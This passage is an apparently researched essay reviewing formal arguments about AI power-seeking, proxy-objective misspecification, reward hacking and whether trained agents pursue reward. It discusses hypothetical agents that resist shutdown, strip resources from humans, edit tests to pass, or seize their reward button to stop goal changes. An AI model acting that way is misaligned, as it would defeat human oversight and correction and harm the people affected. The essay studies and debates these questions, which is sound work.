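In a footnote to this second paper, Turner also concedes that it uses the term "reward function" somewhat loosely when it treats rewards as descriptions of a trained agent's goals. He cites his own argument, also from 2022, that reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. If that argument is right, counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals that trained agents have, and the first theorem alone cannot support a forecast about those agents.

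### Goals that fit the training data

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to close this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that the agent has learned one goal from the set of all goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Then they place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown.

Suppose the robot did all its training in a different building. Its training rewards did not involve the garden, the kitchen, the workshop or this particular off switch, so rearranging the values of the four end states gives another goal that fits the training equally well. If all these rearrangements are equally likely, the robot again avoids shutdown three times in four. Krakovna and Kramár prove a general result of this kind and conclude that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown, given their simplifying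 assumptions.

Their result is closer to real training than the earlier ones because it excludes goals that training would have corrected. But it assumes that the agent has a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from the goals compatible with its training, and that the new situation leads only to states that did not occur in training. Developers can make the last assumption less likely to hold, for example by training the robot with the off switch in many buildings.

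The random draw is harder to justify because it leaves out inductive bias. Nobody has shown that training methods are equally likely to produce "stay on for the garden" and "switch off when asked". Counting arguments about trained networks have the same problem.

In an online discussion of the theorems, Elstner says that Turner's results concern what happens when somebody selects from an ensemble of possible agents, which is weaker than a proof that a given agent will probably seek power. Elstner thinks Krakovna's work bears more directly on particular agents.

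### Whether the count predicts real goals

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against using the theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values, and the theorem contains no model of how an agent acquires values.

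Thorstad returns to the point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), where he imagines meeting an old lady whom he can help across the road, rob, blackmail or murder. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. The four values can again be assigned to the four actions in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best action is a crime. Nobody would conclude that he is 75% likely to commit one, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn made the other arrangements very unlikely. Adding more crimes to the list would do little to change that.

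Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They note that their count weights every member of an orbit equally, although designers are more likely to specify some members than others and usually try to specify a good reward. They add that it may still be hard to find members that don't give an agent an incentive for bad power-seeking. Thorstad replies that the theorem doesn't establish this difficulty, so it needs a separate argument.

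Suppose the designers' efforts make each arrangement with "off" on top 27 times as likely as each of the others. With three rooms, the robot then stays on with a probability of 3/(3 + 27), or 10%. With 999 rooms, the probability rises to 999/(999 + 27), or about 97%. So if good design only multiplies the odds of each good arrangement by some fixed factor, the robot will probably stay on when the environment offers enough options. But the number of rooms is irrelevant if the robot has learned a rule such as "switch off when asked", just as the number of possible crimes is irrelevant to Thorstad. Which of these better describes training is an empirical question that the theorems don't settle.

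The count also depends on what counts as a separate state. Thorstad imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. For the robot, these could be nine different ways of counting sheep. If these nine and the three end states outside Dreamland all have independent rewards, avoiding Dreamland is optimal only three times in 12. Nearly every patient agent would enter a big enough Dreamland.

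A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger would be easy to fix. Or the defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the sheep are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply but thinks it gives up the way of counting that produced the original result. That seems slightly too strong, because one could still count outcomes that differ in ways that might matter to an agent, and the world outside Dreamland plausibly contains more of them. But deciding which differences count requires information about the agent's goals, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed not to need that information.

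Thorstad also complains that the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. In the 2026 paper he points out that language models already have considerable moral understanding. He told GPT-4o, released in 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that developers need not write human values into a system as a crude formula. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do when it acts on its own and a harmful shortcut would work, because a model can describe the right answer without acting on it.

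### What follows from ignorance alone

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim that Thorstad attacks. He asks what someone who knows nothing about an AI agent's goals could still predict about its choices. He does not argue that AI agents will have random goals, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument for catastrophic risk deserves.

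His agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises its expected utility over the final outcomes. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he doesn't need a discounted sum of rewards over time. He draws the utility function from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, gives every range of utility functions some probability, and gives zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

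If one branch of the tree offers all the lotteries of another and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger branch. If that branch extends the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney uses this to defend survival as a convergent goal. With a little idealisation, an agent that stays alive can get whatever outcome its death would have brought by doing nothing. The robot would be in this position if the hallway had its own off switch. A patient robot would then lose nothing by staying on, and would gain whenever one of the rooms was best.

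An agent may also accept losses or take risks to gain power. Suppose "off" is worth 0.5 to the robot, the best room is worth 0.9, and getting smashed while resisting shutdown is worth 0. Resisting has the higher expected value if the chance of getting smashed is below about 44%.

Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. In an example with four possible outcomes, one branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get an equal chance of the other three. The other branch lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first branch, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which branch offers more of the kind of power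 that agents will seek therefore depends on whether they are easy or hard to please.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence might be of limited use for prediction. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power (the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty) or something close to it. Nearly any agent that maximises expected utility would find that chance attractive, unless it already expected a very good outcome or would have to give up a lot to try. The prediction that agents will seek power is much weaker in a world where many agents hold each other in check and pursuing power is risky.

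Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. This is fair if ignorance is the right starting point. A developer who argues that a system is safe because nobody has given it a reason to resist shutdown has to answer Turner's theorem, since an agent may have such a reason under most arrangements of its reward. Someone who forecasts that the system will resist shutdown needs evidence about its training in addition to the theorem.

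### Keeping options open and disempowering people

Even an agent that reliably keeps its options open need not harm anyone. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. A stronger claim is that the agent will pursue power, and the strongest is that it will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

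Thorstad thinks the theorems support at most the weaker claims. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. The off-switch example doesn't show that it does, since the robot might stay on only to water the garden. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

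An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which Thorstad examines at length, does include a conflict over resources. It divides the universe into regions, one of which contains humanity, and the agent gives each region a weight. In a simple version, the agent can destroy a useful bit in any region to gain a unit of energy, then use that energy to create a useful bit elsewhere. If the human region has a weight of 1 and another region has a weight of 2, the agent gains 1 unit of utility from each transfer from the human region to the other. An agent that is indifferent to the human region will strip it of resources whenever doing so yields a net benefit elsewhere.

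Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising. The weights are an input to the model, and if designers give the human region the largest weight, resources flow into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's answer is that the agent will not leave the human region alone, whether or not it gives the region a high weight. If the weight is high, the agent will fill the region with as many useful bits as it can, which may not be what the people living there wanted. But this assumes that the agent's preferences differ from those people's, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares assert but do not derive from the model.

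Tarsney agrees that power in his sense need not come at anyone's expense. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them proposed, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and will not defer to each other, power becomes at least partly competitive, because an agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it.

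The off switch becomes a contest of this kind when the operators want to turn the robot off but staying on would better serve its goal. If the robot prevents them from using the switch, it takes some power from them. To conclude that it would disempower humanity, one would also have to show that its goal is worth pursuing on a far larger scale, that no competing goal would hold it back, and that it could succeed.

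## What follows when the wrong objective is maximised

The power-seeking theorems count over the goals an agent might have. Another line of work assumes that the designers chose the goal and got it partly wrong, and that a capable system then maximises this flawed proxy. Several theorems give conditions under which the result is much worse than the small error in the objective would suggest, so the argument depends on whether those conditions hold for any system that people are likely to build.

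### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The model has four parts:

- A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature, and each feature has a minimum.
- The person's utility U(s) rises with every feature.
- A state s is affordable only if C(s) ≤ 0. The cost C also rises with every feature, so at some point having more of one thing means having less of another.
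- The robot's proxy rises with every feature that it includes, but it leaves out at least one.

The robot may change the world in any way its resources allow, as long as the proxy eventually reaches its highest attainable value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

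Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose the four features start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and cannot fall below 0, so utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four features are at 5. But the proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until the features are at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and utility has fallen to about 14.1.

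The result depends heavily on the assumption that the cost function C rises with every feature, so that letting an omitted feature decline always makes room for more of the others. Many things that people value don't trade off in this way, and the theorem doesn't cover omitted features that support the proxy. For example, a farmer who maximises the harvest over thirty years will look after the soil, even if the objective doesn't include soil, because poor soil means small harvests.

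### When the omission does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may not matter much if the omitted features end up at their minimum. Their main theorem therefore adds a compactness condition, which requires that, for any level of utility u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. They prove that this condition holds exactly when maximising any incomplete proxy would push utility below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough.

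The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In his example, people care equally about happiness (x) and beauty (y), so true utility is x + y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy gives y = 0 and 2ˣ = 19, so x is about 4.25.

| Start | True utility at the start | True utility once the proxy is maximised |
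|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | about 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | about 4.25 |

In the best feasible state, both features are about 3.32 and utility is 6.64. The robot fails to reach this state from either starting point, but it leaves people worse off than before only if they started at (3, 3).

The trade-off gets worse as the robot raises x. From (3, 3), it can raise x to about 3.58 without lowering y, which brings true utility up to 6.58. After that, each extra unit of x lowers y by about 1.5 units at first and by 19 units at the end.

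Compactness holds in this example for every starting point, so it does not distinguish the harmful case from the beneficial one. Neth says the condition is too weak in this respect. The people who start at (2, 2) are safe only because beauty cannot fall below 0. If it could fall to −10, maximising the proxy would leave them with a true utility of about −5.7.

He also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes any utility function that has a lower limit. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which keeps utility between 0 and 1. The ranking of states and the robot's behaviour stay the same. But compactness now fails, because every state has a utility above 0 and the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint is unbounded when the minimums are ignored, as they are in the definition.

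Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the proviso about minimums themselves, so the theorem is not in error, but the proviso is a good reason not to cite the theorem as proof that every incomplete proxy ends in disaster. The objection about lower limits is more serious because it shows that compactness depends on the numbers attached to states, not only on which states people prefer.

Neth proposes two conditions to replace it:

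- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state with the highest possible true utility, some omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

A robot that maximises the proxy will miss the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and will leave people worse off than they were if Actual Balance holds. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). Compressing the utility function does not affect either condition.

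Actual Balance is very close to the conclusion it supports. If we accept that any feasible world without beauty is worse than the present one, the theorem adds only that a full maximiser will bring about such a world. But this closeness makes the condition useful, because we can check whether a real proxy leaves out anything so important that no feasible amount of the rest could make up for losing it. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. If the papers become as insignificant as papers can be, no increase in their number makes up for it. He cautions that his results concern the long run and imply nothing about how soon the harm would occur.

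Designers could try to include every attribute in the proxy. Suppose they include beauty in the example but wrongly give happiness three times as much weight, so that the proxy is 3x + y. The robot then ends at about (3.91, 2.32), with a true utility of 6.23, which is better than either start. However, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a similar model and gives a condition under which some proxies that depend on every attribute are catastrophic.

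### Changing the proxy along the way

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider having the robot keep the omitted features constant. Starting from (3, 3), a robot that holds beauty at 3 ends with a true utility of 6.58, close to the best possible. The remedy is difficult because the robot would have to preserve many features that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is for a person to check on the robot at regular intervals and either give it a new proxy or switch it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider the worst robot that still raises its proxy. Such a robot could destroy a vast amount of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness before the first check. The person's best strategy is therefore to switch it off immediately and get nothing from it. They call this result unsatisfying because the worst case includes robots that do damage for almost no gain.

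Suppose the robot is efficient, meaning roughly that it lowers a feature left out of the proxy only when doing so raises the proxy's value. The person can then guarantee some improvement by including in the proxy the features that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, and by revising the list before the robot has changed the world much.

Neth objects that people would have to measure true utility to find out which features add the most to it, and if they could do that they would not need a proxy. He suggests a less demanding approach, "chill optimization", in which people stop when things start getting worse, look for a better proxy, and try again. They then need to know only whether true utility is going up or down, though even this can be hard to tell if the effects are delayed or something else is causing the decline. An AI system would also have to let people switch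 it off.

### From a worse result to a catastrophe

A fall in utility from 6 to 4.25 is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic. Research on reward hacking also leaves open how bad the outcome is. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable does not settle whether the policy an agent ends up with is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

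Marklund and colleagues try to fill the gap by defining catastrophe. As before, their agent maximises the proxy reward in an environment it knows. The true reward lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. They call such objectives consequentialist.

They compare the agent's performance with two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average true reward that a policy can get if whoever chose it knew nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but does little harm. The primordial value, V̄, is the average true reward when a very capable agent maximises a reward function chosen with the same lack of knowledge. For instance, a superintelligent robot maximising some random function of its camera images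 would do everything in its power to produce images that score well, and the resulting world might look nothing like the present one.

In the cases of interest, V̄ is close to 0 and V₀, the value of doing nothing, is far above it. Performance is catastrophic if the average true reward is below a threshold V†, which can be anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the uninformed reward function. This definition is broad, because if V† equals V₀, anything worse than doing nothing counts as catastrophic. In the energy-grid example, V₀ is the value of the grid as people run it without the agent.

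Their main theorem says how much information about the designer's true reward the proxy must carry for the agent to stay above the threshold. Write q for V̄ + σ̄/2. Under the theorem's conditions, the number of bits is at least

(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))]

The part in square brackets is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Marklund and colleagues show in a simple case that this divergence grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome.

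An agent that knew its environment and tried to bring about a given outcome would succeed with some probability, averaged over the environments it might be in. The number p is the highest such probability for any outcome. It appears in the formula because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each safe outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the agent can expect to go through about a million of them before it finds one it can reach. The proxy therefore has to work as a contingency plan that covers about a million safe outcomes.

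### How much information is too much

Suppose that V† is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a million. The bracketed term is about 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98 bits. Multiplying by a million gives a lower bound of about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

Half a megabyte is the size of a small photograph, so a requirement of that size would not be prohibitive. The true requirement could be much higher, since this is only a lower bound, but the theorem would not show that it was. Other values give very different results:

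| q | p | Lower bound on the information |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 megabytes |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹² | 0.5 terabytes |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 500,000 terabytes |

Making p a million times smaller raises the bound a millionfold, while making q a billion times smaller raises it less than fivefold, because q appears inside a logarithm. The requirement is therefore clearly out of reach only if even the most attainable outcome is extraordinarily hard to bring about.

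For the coding agent that Marklund and colleagues consider, an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will ever observe, and the agent is very unlikely to be able to produce any particular record. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes.

The estimate of terabytes per outcome looks too high. That is the size of a full description of an outcome, but the derivation ties the bracketed term to the information needed to pick out some safe outcome. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to pick one out, however long the full descriptions are. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were as rare as roughly one in 2 to the power of several trillion.

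Acceptable records are arguably that rare, because most conceivable records are noise. If a record contains a trillion meter readings, and each has an even chance of being acceptable, only one record in 2 to the power of a trillion has acceptable readings throughout. But a designer could identify all of those records with one short rule, "keep every reading within these limits", and the theorem's assumptions don't allow for such a rule.

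### The assumptions behind the bound

The theorem assumes that the true reward of each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution. An agent that learned one blackout is bad would then know nothing more about a blackout that begins a second later. People's preferences are not like this, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. They prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The formula is the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

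They argue that grouping might not help much. If similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same environments, a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members. The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. If a group instead contains ten million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, the agent has a better than 99.99% chance of being able to reach at least one, and the lower bound falls from 4 million bits to 4. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes, but the paper gives no estimate of where, so it is hard to say whether the theorem describes a serious obstacle or a trivial one.

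The theorem also requires the designer's preferences to be independent of which outcomes are attainable. They can still be related to which policy leads to which outcome, and this is how doing nothing can turn out well in the model. People have already arranged the grid so that it works if the agent leaves it alone. But an agent rewarded only for outcomes gets no credit for leaving things alone. A reward for acting as the human operators would act falls outside the theorem. Marklund and colleagues accept this, but they think the promise of superintelligence lies in doing things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer, and that this requires rewarding outcomes.

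The designer also has to fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, which is why the contingency plan is needed. If the agent first worked out what it could bring about and then asked, the designer would only have to judge the outcomes within reach, and most of the factor of a million would disappear. Marklund and colleagues name this kind of continual learning as a candidate remedy, but leave to future work the question of when it would avert catastrophe. It would need an agent that asks before it acts and accepts the answer, and an agent already maximising a flawed proxy might have a reason not to do either.

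### Stopping short of the maximum

Marklund and colleagues also study a weaker agent than the exact maximiser in their theorem. It chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (average proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

The starting distribution P₀ is uniform over the best uninformed policies. The second term penalises the agent for moving away from P₀, and λ sets how hard the agent optimises. At λ = 0 the agent stays at P₀, and as λ grows it approaches the full maximiser. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λr), where r is the policy's average proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

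They prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy within that budget, and some λ above 0, with which the agent does better than V₀. The main requirement is that some of the best uninformed policies are sometimes truly better than others. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. On average, the first small step of optimisation follows the copy, because the noise has no consistent direction. The result establishes only that a little optimisation brings some improvement, which might be tiny, and it does not specify which λ a developer should use.

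*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example that uses the same exponential rule. An untuned model produces two ordinary outputs 49% of the time each and a "hack" 2% of the time. The hack gets the highest proxy reward. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the good output, the mediocre output and the hack have true values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and proxy rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7.

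| λ | Good output | Mediocre output | Hack | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 77% | 17% | 5% | 0.78 |
| 50 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.13 |

Moderate optimisation mostly moves probability from the mediocre output to the good one. The hack scores only slightly higher than the good output, so it takes strong optimisation to move much probability from the good output to the hack. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training but not later.

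Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer developers a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy reward so that they don't reduce the true one. They first measured how often over-optimisation does harm in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew true and proxy rewards at random, with the proxies at varying distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Developers do not pick their proxies at random, so this figure may not carry over to real ones.

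Their explanation is geometric. As in Turner and colleagues' framework, each policy corresponds to a list of discounted visit counts, here with one entry for each action in each state. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces, and each reward points in some direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction increases both at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to bend, and continuing in the new direction may reduce the true reward.

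The stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two rewards. The developer tracks how much the proxy rises per unit of distance travelled, and stops when this falls below sin θ times the rate in the proxy's own direction. With θ at 30°, for example, the developer stops when the proxy rises at less than half that rate. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within 30° of the proxy would start to fall.

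The same geometry applies to Neth's example, where the proxy x and the true utility x + y point 45° apart. Starting from (3, 3), the rule stops the robot as soon as it would have to give up beauty, at a true utility of 6.58. Starting from (2, 2), it stops the robot at 6. Fully maximising the proxy led to a true utility of 4.25 in both cases. If the developers wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10°, the robot would continue from (3, 3) until true utility was about 5.7, below its starting value of 6.

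In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule guards against the worst case. It halts training when even one candidate for the true reward would fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding over-optimisation is essential. They suggest estimating θ from how the developers learned the proxy or from expert judgements of the true reward. A low average error on test data is not enough, because of the error-regret mismatch described earlier.

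Real training runs usually stop well short of a perfect maximum, which limits what the catastrophe theorem can establish about the systems they produce. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that comes out of modern industrial AI development, but this claim is about objectives, not the systems trained on them. They acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then deploy the system with its parameters frozen. Such a system does not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective while it is in use. Some researchers worry that it might behave as if it did, and Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to find out when frozen systems are safe. A coding agent rewarded in training for fewer outages might search for whatever policy minimises them, which is the only case the theorem covers, or it might just repeat the kinds of repair that earned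 rewards.

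## Does training on a loss produce an agent that pursues it?

The catastrophe theorem assumes an agent that maximises its proxy reward, and Bengio and colleagues assume one that seeks reward. Alex Turner, who led the work on the first power-seeking theorem, argues that training on a reward does not generally produce such an agent. Paul Christiano thinks there are good reasons to expect that it produces something close to one.

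### Four uses of the word "loss"

Turner thinks that part of the disagreement comes from the word "loss", which people use in four ways. The office robot from earlier provides an example of each:

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| A computation | The software gives today's photo a loss of 0.3, and the training program adjusts the robot's network |
| A mathematical function | The rule that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible photo |
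| A representation of a goal | "This loss captures what we want from a cleaning robot" |
| Something an agent wants | "The robot is trying to get a low loss" |

A loss can change a network only when it is computed, in a particular computer at a particular time. People can also treat the loss as a mathematical function and prove theorems about it. Hubinger's definition of outer alignment is about this function, since it specifies an idealised learner with infinite data.

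It is much less clear what it means for a loss to represent a goal. Turner asks what we should expect if somebody claims to have a loss that is "aligned with" writing good novels. The claim could mean that a system can get a low loss only by writing a good novel, that the text of good novels has the lowest loss in some mathematical idealisation, or that a network trained on this loss will end up writing good novels when asked. The first can be true when the third is false. A panel of perfect judges would give a low loss only to good novels, but a network that starts out producing random letters might never write anything the judges could rate above its other output, and so never improve.

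"The agent wants a low loss" is ambiguous too. The agent might want a certain memory cell to hold a low number, which would give it a reason to overwrite the cell. Or it might want its predictions to match the facts, with the loss function describing how it weighs one error against another. Overwriting the cell would then be pointless. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, points out that a program on a physical computer has no single "reward" to care about. It could care about the output of the reward function, the cell that stores the output, or even the state of one transistor.

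An argument can move between these uses without anyone noticing:

1. The loss is lowest when the camera sees no mess.
2. The developers trained the robot on this loss.
3. So the robot's goal is a photo without mess.
4. So the robot will cover the camera when it can.

The first line, about the function, and the second, about the computation, are both true. The third, about what the robot wants, does not follow from them, because neither describes what the network computes after training has changed it. The argument needs another premise about the effects of training, and the phrase "trained on this loss" makes it easy to overlook that this premise is missing.

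Turner would have developers stop describing losses as representing goals, and instead state how they want the system to think and why they expect a given loss to produce that thinking. One reader objected that the old language usefully distinguishes two failures, rewarding bad behaviour by mistake and rewarding only good behaviour but getting a system with the wrong motive anyway. Turner agrees that the failures differ, but would describe them directly, for example by listing the situations in which the reward favours a bad action.

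### What a reward does to a network

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. This category is slightly broader than that of reward-seekers, because an agent could make these choices without an explicit idea of reward.

The essay is about policy-gradient methods that are model-free, meaning that the training algorithm does not use a model of how the environment works. PPO, a common method for training language models, is one of them. The simplest, REINFORCE, adjusts the network's parameters θ after each action:

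θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment and Gₜ is the discounted reward from step t onwards. The last factor is the direction of adjustment that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ.

Suppose a robot that sees rubbish picks it up with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h is an adjustable number that starts at 0, so at first it picks up the rubbish half the time. If it does so and earns a reward of 1, then with a learning rate of 1 the training algorithm raises h by 1 − p, or 0.5, and p rises to 62%. The robot's network never received the reward as an input, and the adjustment would be the same if nothing in the network represented reward.

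Turner's case that reward will not become an agent's main goal has roughly four premises:

1. A reward makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations.
2. Training mostly builds on what the network already computes. While the robot tidies up, its network is processing images of rubbish, so training strengthens the connection between those images and tidying.
3. Early in training, the network computes little or nothing about reward, so other motives form first.
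4. By the time the agent understands that pressing a button would bring reward, it already has goals such as tidying. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead, so it doesn't.

The first premise describes the update rule. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, but he corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true of policy gradients in general. The second premise is a conjecture about neural networks, which he supports by asking why anyone would expect a robot that tidies a blue room to learn to care about reward rather than blue walls, since both were present whenever it succeeded.

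The third premise no longer holds up well. Language models are trained on large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have a concept of reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner has since conceded this, and he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He adds that their training data includes many stories in which clever AI systems seek reward, which the models might imitate. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code is reward hacking, but he thinks it may only have found an unintended way to do the task.

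The fourth premise assumes that an agent will protect its current goals, which is itself a claim about instrumental convergence. The premise is not very reassuring, because an agent that doesn't seek reward may still seek power. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the essay, remarks that such an agent would probably still want control of the button, to stop people from changing its goals.

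### Convergence theorems and exploration

One might defend the optimal-agent assumption by pointing to theorems that say when a learning algorithm converges on an optimal policy. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward the agent can collect from each state and repeatedly updates every estimate:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

In a corridor where the tenth move earns a reward of 100 and γ is 0.9, the first round of updates gives a value above 0 only to the last position before the reward. Each further round gives the position one step earlier a value a tenth lower. After ten rounds, the starting position has a value of about 38.7, so an agent that could instead take a reward of 1 at the start now walks down the corridor. In Turner's version, a very rewarding drug is on the other side of the world, and the algorithm eventually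 sends the agent to get it.

Value iteration can do this because it is given the rules of the whole environment. An agent that learns from its own actions has to reach the end of the corridor before the reward there can affect it, and the usual convergence guarantees assume that it keeps trying every action in every state. Turner objects that a real agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself, the same problem that Kosoy's traps raise. He concludes that the convergence theorems do not apply to real agents "even a little—even in spirit".

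This objection is overstated for systems that practise where mistakes do little harm. A coding agent can attempt millions of problems in a sandbox, and if it sometimes passes by editing the tests instead of fixing the program, training will reinforce that behaviour. The objection is stronger for actions that an agent is unlikely to try in training, such as taking over the computers that run it.

### The raspberry and the blueberry

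In the comments on the essay, Turner describes an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each of which brings a reward of 1. It then faces a maze containing a blueberry that brings a reward of 100, and he asks whether training will force it to get the blueberry.

Suppose the agent goes for the blueberry with probability p and otherwise gets a raspberry. If p depends on h as before, one update changes h by an average of

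α × 99 × p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is about 25α. If p is one in a billion, it is about 0.0000001α, and the agent has only a 0.1% chance of trying the blueberry even once in a million mazes, so even an enormous reward has almost no effect. Turner adds that a sufficiently reflective agent might keep p near 0 on purpose, because it would foresee that eating the blueberry would turn it into an agent that looks for blueberries. People avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

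The commenter jacob_cannell replies that this combination of abilities is bizarre. He argues that an agent that can predict how the blueberry would change it can also predict the blueberry's reward, and that any sensible agent that plans with a model of the world would get the blueberry. He offers to bet that EfficientZero, an existing algorithm of this type, would get it. Turner answers that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing long before they knew about the brain's reward circuits. He says he wanted to show only that an agent could avoid the blueberry, and is not sure when one would.

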